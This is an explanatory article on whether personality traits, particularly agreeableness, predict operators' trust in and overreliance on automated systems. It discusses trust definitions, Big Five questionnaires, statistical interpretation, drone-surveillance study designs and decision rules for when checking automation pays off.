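# Personality traits as predictors of operators' trust in and overreliance on automated systems

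## Operators, trust and personality traits

In human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, an operator is the person who works with an automated system and remains responsible for the outcome. Operators differ in how far they trust these systems. One follows a warning device without checking it, while a colleague with the same device checks it every few minutes. Researchers have asked whether broad personality traits, which also show in how people treat colleagues or keep a desk, explain part of this difference.

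An operator watching images from several drones may also have to use a joystick to keep a drifting marker on its target. An automated detector checks the images and displays "Danger" or "Clear," but it is good rather than perfect. After each verdict, the operator can act at once or look at the images first, which takes time and lets the marker drift. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 participants fill in a long survey about themselves and then perform a simulated surveillance task of this general kind. Two operators who see the same verdicts, right and wrong, might still behave differently, with one looking at the images twice in an hour and the other forty times. The question is whether a researcher could have predicted which operator would look more often from their answers to a personality questionnaire alone.

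Both too much and too little trust in automation have done damage. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes pilots who did not take manual control even as the autopilot crashed their Airbus A320, and the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because the crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. It also mentions paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. These cases show why it would matter if personality contributed to such outcomes, but none shows that it did.

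If personality predicted overreliance well, an employer could consider it when choosing people to monitor a plant or a radar screen. A trainer could give extra practice in checking to trainees who seem likely to skip it, and could use a less accurate predictor than the employer, because an unneeded hour of practice does less harm than unfairly refusing someone a job. The question also matters for the supervision of AI, where a common safeguard is a person who reviews the system's output and can overrule it. If willingness to check depends on personality, that safeguard would be stronger with some reviewers than with others. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) already applies concepts from research on trust in automation to people who choose between relying on an AI's output and acting on their own. According to *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026),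 however, that research explains only part of how users respond to AI chatbots and leaves out how user and chatbot influence each other.

### What trust in automation means

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either another person or an automated system, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability." The drone operator is uncertain because they cannot know whether a particular "Clear" is correct, and vulnerable because they will be held responsible if a threat is missed. On this account, trust is hardly relevant for an operator who inspects every image anyway, because they do not depend on the detector.

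Defining trust as an attitude distinguishes it from behavior. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behavior as far as circumstances allow. In the drone example, the operator believes that the detector has mostly been right and therefore feels that it will help, which is trust. The operator then intends to accept its next verdict and does so, which is reliance. The sequence can break at any step. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own ability also affect reliance. Trust therefore guides reliance, as Lee and See put it, but does not completely determine it.

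Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, whose 1995 definition comes from research on organizations, instead define trust as an intention, namely a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. *Trust Us*, an analysis of these two much-cited definitions, combines them in a simple model in which a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. Under that model, two operators with the same opinion of the detector could still behave differently because one of them sees more danger in a mistake.

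Nobody can observe trust directly. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust in automated vehicles* that observers instead see behavior, such as reliance. Researchers therefore ask operators to rate their trust on a questionnaire. This rating, called stated trust, may not match what operators go on to do. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) also distinguishes trust, an attitude of the human, from trustworthiness, a property of the robot. A high trust rating is therefore not evidence of overreliance, which means following a system more than its accuracy and the effort of checking it justify.

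### Where personality enters

Researchers usually sort the sources of an operator's trust in a system at a given moment into three layers, following Hoff and Bashir (2015). Their review covered 127 studies in which people worked with an automated system toward some goal.

Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust automation. A drone operator with high dispositional trust assumes, even before the first session, that machines mostly do their job. Situational trust depends on current conditions, such as fog over the terrain or how confident the operator is in what they can see. Learned trust comes from what the operator knows about the system. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* follows Hoff and Bashir in dividing it into initial and dynamic learned trust. Initial learned trust exists before the first use and might be based on a manual that gives the detector's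 accuracy as 90%. Dynamic learned trust forms during use and would probably drop after three false alarms in a row.

Walker and colleagues object that Hoff and Bashir do not clearly separate situational from learned trust, so researchers use the terms interchangeably or in conflicting senses. For example, if three false alarms all occur in fog, it is unclear which of the two they change. Walker and colleagues propose a simpler division between expectations, which a person has before using the system, and calibration, in which the person adjusts their trust to what the system proves able to do.

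Walker and colleagues list personality, along with age, gender and culture, in the dispositional layer of trust, which shapes operators' expectations. A trait such as agreeableness would therefore affect reliance indirectly. It may incline a person to trust machines in general, which may raise their trust in a particular detector and lead them to check less often. The trait should matter most at the start, when the operator has little else to go on, and less as experience accumulates. But personality may also affect how people react to a false alarm, not only what they expected beforehand. Chung and Yang designed their study around this possibility, looking for links between personal characteristics and how trust changes over a session.

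### The Big Five and how questionnaires score them

The Big Five model describes personality with five broad traits. Each trait is a matter of degree, and most people fall near the middle. The items in the right-hand column below come from the Big Five Inventory–2, a 60-item questionnaire that Soto and John (2017) developed in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* as a major revision of an older one.

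| Trait | Everyday example of a person high in it | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Picks up a difficult novel out of curiosity | "Is original, comes up with new ideas" |
| Conscientiousness | Pays the bills before they are due | "Is persistent, works until the task is finished" |
| Extraversion | Starts conversations with strangers on a train | "Shows a lot of enthusiasm" |
| Agreeableness | Lets a colleague's sharp remark pass, supposing it was a bad day | "Assumes the best about people" |
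| Neuroticism | Lies awake over an email that may have sounded rude | "Is temperamental, gets emotional easily" |

Soto and John recount that, for the original inventory, a panel of expert judges reviewed an existing list of 300 adjectives and picked those that fitted one of the five traits. Researchers then tested the selection against observers' descriptions of other people. About 100 adjectives remained, and these formed the basis for the questionnaire's wording.

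In the version that UC San Diego hosts, respondents rate each item from 1 ("disagree strongly") to 5 ("agree strongly"). Some items describe the opposite of the trait. For example, agreeing with "Sometimes behaves irresponsibly" indicates lower conscientiousness, so the researcher reverses the answer by subtracting it from 6, which turns a 5 into a 1. The trait score is the average of the answers after this step. There is no natural cut-off above which a person counts as agreeable, for example, so a score of 3.8 is meaningful only in comparison with other people's scores.

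The 60-item version has twelve items per trait, in three groups of four that cover narrower traits called facets. Answering sixty items takes time, and researchers often want to measure many things besides personality. Chung and Yang's survey covered 28 dimensions and would have needed 336 questions at twelve items per dimension. Short forms are therefore appealing. The BFI-10 has two items per trait, and the Mini-IPIP, another widely used questionnaire, has four.

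Shorter scales measure less precisely. If a respondent hesitates between 3 and 4 on one item, the choice changes the average score by half a point on a two-item scale, a quarter of a point on a four-item scale and less than a tenth of a point on a twelve-item scale. With more items, these random errors tend to cancel out, and a score with less random error can correlate more strongly with other measures.

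The short forms also differ in what they measure as agreeableness. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) used the BFI-10 and lists its two agreeableness items: whether respondents are trusting and, reverse-scored, whether they find fault with others. Trust therefore makes up half of that agreeableness score. In the 60-item questionnaire, trust in other people is one of three agreeableness facets and makes up a third of the score. The four agreeableness items of the Mini-IPIP cover sympathy and interest in other people, but not trust. Two studies can therefore both relate "agreeableness" to trust in a machine when only one of them is partly comparing trust in people with trust in the machine. Comparing their results requires knowing which questionnaire each one used.

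Risk propensity is a person's general tendency to take or avoid risks, and is not one of the Big Five traits. If two operators think equally well of the detector, the one with higher risk propensity would be more willing to risk relying on it.

### How to read the evidence

Most of the evidence comes as correlations. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1. A positive value means that operators who score higher on a trait also tend to score higher on the other measure, such as a trust rating. A negative value means that they tend to score lower, and 0 means that the two have no straight-line relation. For example, r = .15 between agreeableness and stated trust would mean that more agreeable operators tend to report more trust, but only weakly.

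Squaring r gives the share of variance that the two measures have in common. Variance measures how much people differ, as the average squared distance of their scores from the mean. Here r² = .15 × .15 = .0225, so differences in agreeableness go along with about 2% of the variance in trust. The other 98% is related to something else, including error in both measurements. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 55% of the operators in the more agreeable half will be above the midpoint in trust, against 45% in the less agreeable half. That is a real difference across a large workforce, but it is almost useless for predicting one operator's trust, because knowing the person's agreeableness makes the typical error only about 1% smaller.

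The theory could still be right with a correlation of this size. It holds that the trait leads to a general tendency to trust machines, which leads to trust in this detector, which leads to less checking. If each of these three links were a correlation of .53, which most psychologists would call large, and the trait acted only through this chain, the correlation between the trait and less checking would be .53 × .53 × .53, or about .15.

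Many studies report a standardized coefficient, usually written β, in place of r or beside it. It comes from a regression, a calculation that predicts one measure from one or more others. A β of .15 for agreeableness means that if two operators differ by one standard deviation in agreeableness and are equal on every other predictor in the model, the more agreeable one should score .15 standard deviations higher in trust. On a seven-point rating with a standard deviation of 1, that is 0.15 points. β equals r when the model has a single predictor, but the two can differ when it has several, because β depends on which other predictors the model includes. The square of β is then no longer a share of variance. A coefficient not labeled "standardized" is in the raw units of the questionnaires, so its size cannot be compared across studies with different scales.

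The p-value is the probability of finding a correlation at least as far from zero as the one observed, in a sample of the same size, if there were no correlation in the wider population. It is not the probability that the finding is a fluke, nor a measure of how large the effect is. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below .05. The same weak correlation can be significant or not, depending on the number of participants. An r of .15 gives a p-value of about .30 with 50 operators, .09 with 130, and .03 with 200.

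The result with 130 operators has a p-value between .05 and .10, which some authors call "marginally significant." This term overstates the evidence, because the result misses the usual .05 standard, which is itself not strict. Even when no relation exists, one test in ten will produce a p-value below .10. A 95% confidence interval is more informative because it gives the range of population values that fit reasonably well with the data. For r = .15 and 130 operators, it runs from about −.02 to .31, so the true correlation could be zero or twice as large as the one in the sample.

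## Telling overreliance from justified reliance

How much a correlation between a trait and behavior shows depends on how the behavior was measured. When a drone operator takes no action after the detector reports "Clear," they may have checked the images and agreed, or not looked at all. A log of reported threats is the same in both cases, although only the operator who did not look depended on the detector.

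Researchers separate these cases with conditional probabilities (the probability of one thing given another). The definitions below come from *Individual Characteristics and Operator Dependence Behaviors in Human-Automation Interaction* (Hidalgo, Schuler and Yang, 2024), a study in which 52 students did the drone task, and *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a dissertation that uses the same kind of task.

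| Measure | Conditional probability |
|---|---|
| Blind compliance | P(reports a threat without checking, given an alarm) |
| Blind non-compliance | P(reports nothing without checking, given an alarm) |
| Blind reliance | P(reports nothing without checking, given "Clear") |
| Blind non-reliance | P(reports a threat without checking, given "Clear") |
| Cross-checking | P(looks at the images, given an alarm), and the same given "Clear" |

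For each verdict, the rates of the two blind responses and of cross-checking add up to 1. Suppose an operator sees "Clear" 40 times, takes no action 30 times without looking at the images, and looks at them the other 10 times. Blind reliance is then 30/40, or .75, and cross-checking is .25. Chung and Yang instead calculated a single rate of blind following over all 100 trials, which combines responses to alarms with responses to "Clear."

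Compliance and reliance, unless described as "blind," also include cases in which the operator checked first. Schuler calls this combined measure "agreement" and warns that it can mislead. An operator who inspects every image will agree with the detector as often as it is right, so agreement rises with the detector's accuracy even if the operator never depends on the detector.

### Misuse, complacency and automation bias

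These probabilities describe what an operator did, but they don't show whether it was an error. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the terms misuse and disuse for errors. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped.

A high rate of blind reliance does not by itself show misuse, so a standard is needed to tell them apart. Schuler describes one by Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) that compares the aid's accuracy with the operator's. Operators misuse an aid if they trust it when it is less accurate than they are, and disuse it if they distrust it when it is more accurate. This standard ignores the time and effort that checking takes. An operator who never makes a mistake when inspecting images would be misusing any imperfect detector they trusted, however little time they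 had to inspect the images.

Two other terms often appear as near-synonyms of overreliance. The first, complacency, occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of studies on both subjects. An example is a drone operator who watches the drifting marker so closely that they stop looking at the images.

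*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, in severe cases even against contradictory evidence. The bias can lead people to make wrong decisions, either through errors of omission, when they fail to act because the system gave no alert, or errors of commission, when they follow its incorrect directions. In one of the paper's cases, a faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. People accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that it was wrong, and preferred the unlikely explanation that hundreds of postmasters were thieves.

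Researchers have not always distinguished between the two terms. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) gives both as names for the same early finding, that people trusted computer advice even when it was clearly wrong. Overreliance does not depend on either cause. A fully attentive operator may overrely because a manual wrongly gives the detector's accuracy as 99%, and an operator who pays little attention may not be overrelying if the detector is almost perfect.

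### The same detector in two settings

Chung and Yang assigned each participant to one of five reliability levels, from 62% to 70%. These are the counts for the lowest and highest levels over 100 trials.

| | 62% reliability | 70% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (alarm, threat present) | 8 | 40 |
| Misses ("Clear," threat present) | 2 | 10 |
| False alarms (alarm, no threat) | 36 | 20 |
| Correct rejections ("Clear," no threat) | 54 | 30 |
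| How often an alarm is right | 8 of 44 (18%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| How often "Clear" is right | 54 of 56 (96%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

The last two rows show the positive predictive value for alarms and the negative predictive value for "Clear." These matter more to an operator than overall reliability, because the operator is always responding to one particular verdict. The 70% detector has the higher overall reliability, but its "Clear" is wrong seven times as often as the other detector's.

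In both conditions, the detector catches 80% of the threats (8 of 10, or 40 of 50) and correctly clears 60% of the harmless sites (54 of 90, or 30 of 50). Only the number of threats differs. When threats are rare, most alarms are false and nearly every "Clear" is right. An operator who never checks a "Clear" could therefore go from sensible to reckless just by taking the same device to a more dangerous area.

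### When a check is worth its cost

How reckless the habit is depends on what a mistake costs and what a check costs. Schuler presents a decision rule, proposed by Yang, that compares the expected payoffs. If a look at the images always reveals the truth, an operator who checks gets the full points for a correct answer, minus the cost of checking. An operator who follows the verdict blindly gets the full points when it is right and loses them when it is wrong. Checking is therefore better than blind following when

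P(the verdict is wrong) × loss from a mistake > cost of checking.

In the drone task, a correct answer in the detection task earns up to 5 points and a wrong one earns nothing. Missing a real threat loses somewhat less than 5 points, because the reward for reporting it shrinks over time. Using the full 5 points, blind reliance on "Clear" loses an average of 2/56 × 5, or 0.18 points, in the 62% condition and 10/40 × 5, or 1.25 points, in the 70% condition. If each check took, for illustration, 0.5 points off the score, the operator should accept "Clear" without checking in the 62% condition but check it in the 70% condition.

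An operator can also do the opposite of what the detector indicates, again without looking. The table shows the average number of points lost per verdict for each response.

| Verdict | Follow blindly | Reject blindly | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Clear," 62% condition | 0.18 | 4.82 | 0.50 |
| "Clear," 70% condition | 1.25 | 3.75 | 0.50 |
| Alarm, 62% condition | 4.09 | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Alarm, 70% condition | 1.67 | 3.33 | 0.50 |

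With this point loss per check, checking every alarm is best in both conditions. But a check in the actual experiment lost far more points, because the marker drifted while the participant looked at the images. Schuler compared tracking scores in 12,500 trials, some with a check and some without, and found a difference of 3.97 points per trial. With 3.97 in the last column, checking is never the best response. The operator should then follow "Clear" without checking in both conditions, ignore alarms in the 62% condition and follow them in the 70% condition.

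The estimate of 3.97 is rough, since participants chose when to look, and those who looked often may have been worse at tracking anyway. However, Chung and Yang's results suggest the same conclusion. The participants who trusted their detector least looked at the images in 78% of trials, against 51% in the largest group. They finished with fewer points (963 against 1,082) and were not significantly better at detecting threats. Under this task's scoring, they probably checked too much.

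Higher stakes can reverse the conclusion. If a missed threat lost the operator 100 points, blind reliance on the "Clear" that is right 96% of the time would lose about 3.6 points on average, and giving up 0.5 points for a check would be worthwhile. Costs can also justify blind compliance. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyzes the case of a control-room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Given the costs and probabilities, the best strategy is to start cleaning after every alert, even when the operator suspects it is false. The operator then contributes nothing to the decision, which is a reason to question the design of the job but not the operator's behavior.

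The rule uses the true probabilities, which Schuler did not tell participants. Participants had to estimate them from feedback after each trial. After five "Clear" verdicts in the 70% condition, about one participant in five would not yet have seen a miss. Such a participant might reasonably rely on "Clear" more than the rule allows.

### How studies of AI advice measure reliance

Experiments on AI advice must also separate agreement from dependence, and most do so by having participants answer alone, then see the AI's answer and give a final one. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 used this sequence. The first answer serves the same purpose as the record of cross-checking in the drone task, because it shows what the person would have done without the advice. Asking for it also changes the situation, since participants can no longer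 skip forming their own judgment.

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four possible outcomes when either the person or the AI is right at first and the other is wrong.

| Starting point | Keeps first answer | Switches to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Person right, AI wrong | Correct self-reliance | Overreliance |
| Person wrong, AI right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

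If the person and the AI agree from the start, researchers can't tell from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI. They therefore calculate two rates from cases in which the two disagree. Relative self-reliance is how often a person who starts with the right answer keeps it when the AI's advice is wrong. Relative AI reliance is how often a person who starts with a wrong answer switches to the right one when the AI recommends it. An operator who relies on the AI appropriately scores high on both.

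Other studies measure overreliance more simply, as how often people follow wrong advice, and underreliance as how often they reject correct advice. In Raees and Papangelis's sample, 13 studies used this measure of overreliance and only 8 used the one for underreliance. Eight studies used the switch fraction, the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the AI's.

The switch fraction cannot distinguish justified reliance from overreliance. Suppose two people each disagree with an AI on 20 questions, and the AI is right on 10 of them and the person on the other 10. The first person switches to the AI's answer on 8 of the questions where it is right and 2 where it is wrong. The second switches on 2 where it is right and 8 where it is wrong. Both have a switch fraction of 50%, even though the first person used the advice much better.

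Researchers can distinguish overreliance from justified reliance when a task has correct answers. Some tasks have none, for example when participants choose the more attractive of two logos and learn which one the AI prefers. A participant who switches has been influenced, but researchers can't classify the switch as overreliance or justified reliance because neither logo is the right answer. More switching in such a task is evidence only of more influence. Even when a task has correct answers, a trait's correlation with switching doesn't show which kind of reliance the trait predicts. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants who scored higher in openness relied less on an AI's advice (p = .035), but that correlation alone doesn't show whether the advice they resisted was good or bad.

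Counting how often people follow wrong advice can make a sensible strategy look like overreliance. An operator in the 62% condition who follows every "Clear" accepts both of the wrong ones, and 100% is the worst possible score on this measure. Yet if each check loses the operator 0.5 points, no other fixed response to "Clear" loses fewer points.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define reliance as the probability of choosing the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own, and overreliance as any reliance above the rational decision-maker's level. They divide the points people lose into reliance loss, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

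Guo and colleagues applied the division to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI more often than was best, but that this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions, so telling these participants to trust it less would not have solved their main problem.

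### What a study of traits must measure

Suppose that agreeable operators follow 70% of "Clear" verdicts without checking, that other operators follow 50%, and that both groups check the rest and lose 0.5 points per check. In the 62% condition, agreeable operators lose an average of 0.28 points per "Clear" and the others lose 0.34, so agreeableness goes with better decisions. In the 70% condition, agreeable operators lose 1.03 points and the others lose 0.88. The correlation between agreeableness and blind reliance could be identical in the two conditions, but it would be evidence of overreliance only in the 70% condition. It would not be evidence of overreliance there either if operators lost 3.97 points per check.

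Evidence that a trait raises reliance therefore doesn't show that it raises overreliance. To show overreliance, researchers need to know how often each kind of verdict from the system is wrong, how much harm a mistake does, and how much time and effort a check takes. They also need a record of whether the operator checked the verdict, or of what the operator would have answered alone. The trait must predict reliance beyond the best level for that task. Hidalgo and colleagues, for example, correlated traits with the rate of blind reliance, which doesn't establish whether a higher rate was excessive.

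Telling overreliance from justified reliance requires measuring how people respond to correct output as well as to errors. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of how people check the answers of conversational AI, cites earlier work in which users with more trust in automation accepted AI output with less scrutiny, while those with less trust needlessly dismissed correct information. Counting only accepted errors would make the distrustful users look more skilled than they were. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore recommends that tests of how well people work with AI measure both whether they catch errors and whether they leave correct output alone. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) likewise describes past research that measured reliance on desirable and undesirable output separately. For a personality trait,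 this means testing whether operators who score high on it accept more incorrect output than others, and whether they also make better use of correct output.

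## Agreeableness and trust in machines

Agreeable people tend to think well of others, so agreeableness is the Big Five trait with the most obvious connection to trust. In *Personality Openness Predicts Driver Trust in Automated Driving*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2020) expected this connection to extend to machines. They reasoned that an automated driving system cooperates with the driver to achieve a safe trip, so drivers who cooperate easily with people might trust the system more. In their study, 28 students spent about 40 minutes in a simulated car that mostly drove itself. Agreeableness did not correlate significantly with the students' trust.

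This is only weak evidence against the idea. With 28 participants, a correlation has to reach about .37 to be significant. If the true correlation were .15, a study of this size would detect it only about 12% of the time.

### The carry-over argument

The reasoning behind the expectation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Agreeable people trust other people more than disagreeable people do.
2. People who trust other people more also trust machines more.
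3. Therefore, agreeable people trust machines more.

Both premises of this argument are about averages, so the conclusion does not follow from them. Suppose agreeableness correlates at .50 with trust in people, and trust in people correlates at .30 with trust in machines. If agreeableness is related to trust in machines only through trust in people, the correlation between them is .50 × .30, or .15. But agreeable people might also trust machines less for another reason, such as preferring to deal with a person. The two correlations alone are consistent with any correlation from −.68 to .98 between agreeableness and trust in machines. Two positive correlations guarantee that the third is positive only if their squares add up to more than 1, and here they add up to .34.

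Trust in people may carry over to machines for several reasons. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) describes trust in technology as a specific form of a person's general tendency to trust people, modified by their experience with technology. It draws on the "computers are social actors" theory, according to which people automatically apply social categories to machines and treat them considerately. An operator who readily trusts colleagues might therefore trust a detector out of habit.

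Schepman and Rodway (2023), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, suggest another route to trust in machines. Because people design every AI application, a person who trusts people in general may also trust the designers. On this view, an operator can trust the detector without treating it as a social being, as long as they assume its engineers did their job.

The main difficulty for the carry-over argument is that trust in a person includes beliefs about motives, which a drone detector does not have. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman distinguished beliefs about another party's ability, benevolence and integrity. An agreeable person's generosity mostly concerns the last two, as when they attribute a colleague's sharp remark to a bad day. A detector's errors reflect only its ability, and a kind view of people's intentions is no reason to think that a detector that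 is 70% reliable is right more often than that. Carry-over should therefore be weak for a simple alarm, and stronger when a machine seems to have intentions or when the operator is judging the company behind it.

Schepman and Rodway also mention a more basic objection by Ryan, who considers "trust" the wrong word for reliance on AI because trust is a relation between beings with emotions. People do use the word for machines, but if they mean something different by it, questionnaires on trust in people and trust in machines may measure largely different things.

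### Going along to avoid conflict

Agreeable people might also follow a machine without trusting it. Nordhoff and Lehtonen (2025), in *Examining the effect of personality on user acceptance of conditionally automated vehicles*, describe agreeable people as having a strong need for social harmony and associate the trait with "friendly compliance." Compliance here means giving way to other people, not acting on an alarm. A person who gives way easily may go along with others despite having doubts, and an operator of this kind might accept an aid's verdict in the same way.

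It is hard to see how this would work with the drone detector, because an operator who looks at the images after a "Clear" isn't contradicting anyone who could take offense. The operator could still be avoiding conflict with people, such as a supervisor who bought the detector and dislikes seeing staff second-guess it. In that case, agreeableness should matter only when the supervisor can see what the operator does.

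Conflict avoidance is more plausible with conversational AI. A chatbot answers in full sentences and may defend its answer when a user objects, so disagreeing with it can feel like disagreeing with a person. If people do treat computers as social actors, some agreeable users will give way. Under this account, agreeableness should have a larger effect on how often people follow chatbots than on how often they follow alarms. It should also affect behavior even where it does not affect reported trust. Under the carry-over argument, agreeableness should affect trust first. So far the evidence does not favor conflict avoidance. In a 2026 chatbot experiment, agreeableness predicted more trust but less reliance.

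*Supporting Cognition With Modern Technology* (Grinschgl and Neubauer, 2022) reports a survey of 467 people that measured general trust in AI with seven items. It gives separate correlations for two facets of agreeableness, altruism and concession. Concession, the facet closest to giving way, correlated with trust in AI at only .03. This is a weak test of the account, which is mainly about behavior, because a person may give way to a system they distrust.

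### Trust as part of the agreeableness score

The premise that agreeable people trust other people is partly true by definition when researchers measure agreeableness with the BFI-10, because agreeing with its item "generally trusting" raises a person's agreeableness score. The Mini-IPIP does not ask about trust, so the premise could turn out to be false when researchers use that scale.

This shared content can produce a correlation between agreeableness and trust in machines even if the rest of the trait is irrelevant. Suppose a score is the average of two equally variable items. If the items correlate with trust in a machine at a and b, and with each other at c, the score correlates with trust in the machine at

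(a + b) / √(2 + 2c).

Suppose that in some workforce, trust in people correlates at .20 with trust in the detector, while the other parts of agreeableness, such as sympathy and courtesy, correlate at 0 with trust in the detector. Suppose also that all parts of agreeableness correlate at .20 with each other. The two-item score then correlates with trust in the detector at .20 / √2.4, or about .13. The table shows what different researchers would find in this workforce if their scales had no random error.

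| Measure of "agreeableness" | Share that covers trust | Correlation with trust in the detector |
|---|---|---|
| "Generally trusting" alone | All | .20 |
| BFI-10 | One of two items | .13 |
| 60-item Big Five Inventory–2 | One of three facets | .10 |
| Mini-IPIP | None | .00 |

A reader who compared the four results would see an inconsistent literature, although the workforce is the same in every row.

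The item "generally trusting" also does not specify whom or what the respondent trusts. Most people probably think of other people when they answer it. But if a respondent also thinks of navigation systems or online banking, the answer partly measures trust in machines, which is what researchers want to predict from it.

Including trust in agreeableness is reasonable, since trusting people also tend to be considerate. But the overlap affects how a correlation between agreeableness and trust in machines should be interpreted. If only the trust items produce the correlation, managers have no reason to worry that kind and courteous operators will check the automation too little, and researchers would do better to measure trust in people directly.

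### Does trust in people carry over?

The best-known evidence for the carry-over step comes from Kraus and colleagues (2021), who studied trust in automated driving with path models. A path model combines several regressions, so that one trait can predict another, which in turn predicts an outcome. Their models began with broad traits, followed by narrower ones such as trust in other people and affinity for technology. The general tendency to trust automation and a person's prior acceptance of automated driving came next, and trust in an automated driving system came last.

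According to Grinschgl and Neubauer's summary of the findings, more agreeable people and more extraverted people trusted others more, and people who trusted others more also trusted automated driving more. This gives some support to both premises of the carry-over argument, and it links agreeableness to trust in the machine only indirectly, through trust in people.

Kraus and colleagues refined the model in one study and replicated it in an independent sample, where it again explained a large proportion of the differences in trust. This result provides little evidence about agreeableness, however. Someone who already accepts automated driving is likely to trust an automated car, so the traits most closely related to that trust may account for most of the differences the model explained. In their summary of the two studies, Kraus and colleagues list extraversion, neuroticism and self-esteem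 as the basic traits that the combined evidence supports, but not agreeableness. The models also cannot establish cause, because researchers cannot assign participants to be trusting or suspicious.

Trust in people seems to be a fairly weak guide to trust in machines. *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology* (2024) reports that Kraus and colleagues found trust in people predicted trust in automated driving less well than the tendency to trust automation did. The paper, which includes an online study with 669 participants, likewise found that trust in people was less closely related to technology-related outcomes than trust in automated technology was.

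Grinschgl and Neubauer found even weaker relationships with trust in AI. Agreeableness as a whole correlated with it at .02, and trust in other people at .08, which was not significant. They concluded that they could not confirm the finding of Kraus and colleagues. But the 95% confidence interval for the .08 correlation runs from about −.01 to .17, so the data are about as consistent with a weak positive correlation as with none.

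Even if the true correlation between trust in people and trust in AI is .08, agreeableness would be a very weak predictor of trust in AI. If agreeableness correlates with trust in people at .50 and is related to trust in AI only through trust in people, it would correlate with trust in AI at .04. A study would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that small. Most studies of operators have a small fraction of that number.

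Schepman and Rodway's results suggest that agreeableness and trust in people are related to different attitudes toward AI. They used a short version of the Big Five Inventory–2, in which agreeableness includes a trust facet, and put the traits into the same regressions as a separate measure of general trust. People with more general trust had more positive views of AI's benefits. More agreeable people were more forgiving of its negative aspects, which were measured with items such as "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors." Since general trust was in the same model, the second result is unlikely to reflect only trust in people and looks more like leniency. Such leniency is different from trust in a particular system, because an operator could forgive a detector's false alarms without expecting its next alarm to be right.

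### What a count of positive findings shows

One of the most frequently cited positive results comes from Chien and colleagues (2016), who studied trust in automation in the United States, Taiwan and Turkey and measured personality with the Big Five Inventory. Li and colleagues report that people higher in agreeableness and in conscientiousness had more initial trust in automation in general. The other three traits had no significant relation to it.

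The result concerns trust in automation as a category, before use of any particular system, which is when personality should matter most according to the layered account of trust. The three national groups also differed in trust, with the American group highest and the Turkish group lowest. If the Americans in the sample also scored higher in agreeableness, agreeableness and trust could correlate across the whole sample even if they were unrelated within each country. The correlation supports the carry-over argument only if it also holds within each group.

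A systematic review from 2022 covers 58 papers on personality and trust in AI systems, a category that in the review includes robots, automated vehicles and chatbots. Eighteen of the papers studied the whole Big Five, and two more studied agreeableness alone. Nine papers, including those by Chien and colleagues and by Kraus and colleagues, reported a positive link between agreeableness and trust. The review lists no paper with a negative link, and it describes the evidence that agreeableness and openness increase trust as "overwhelming."

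The way the reviewers collected results does not justify that word. They recorded statistically significant relationships, typically those highlighted in a paper's abstract or discussion, and left out correlations near zero. They note that many of the hypothesized relationships were not significant. The review therefore shows that nine papers found a link, but not how large it was or how many comparable tests found none. Twenty papers studied the whole Big Five or agreeableness alone, and a few more used other personality models. With those papers as a rough denominator, fewer than half reported a positive link.

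The nine papers provide some evidence about the direction of the relation. If agreeableness had no relation to trust anywhere, about one test in 40 would be both significant and positive. Twenty papers with one test each would then produce half a significant positive result on average, and nine would be extremely unlikely. But assuming one test per paper is too generous, because a researcher may ask about trust before, during and after a task and highlight whichever result is significant. Researchers may also leave studies without significant results unpublished. Both practices make nine positive results more likely to occur by chance, although they would explain the absence of negative results only if researchers also preferred results that matched their expectations.

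The count tells even less about size. About 40% of studies would find a significant positive link in each of these situations:

| True correlation | Participants per study |
|---|---|
| .30 | 33 |
| .15 | 130 |
| .05 | 1,170 |

If the correlation between agreeableness and trust were .30, agreeableness would be related to 9% of the variance in trust; if it were .05, to only 0.25%. A reviewer cannot tell these cases apart by counting significant findings, and would have to combine the correlations and sample sizes from every study, including those with nonsignificant results.

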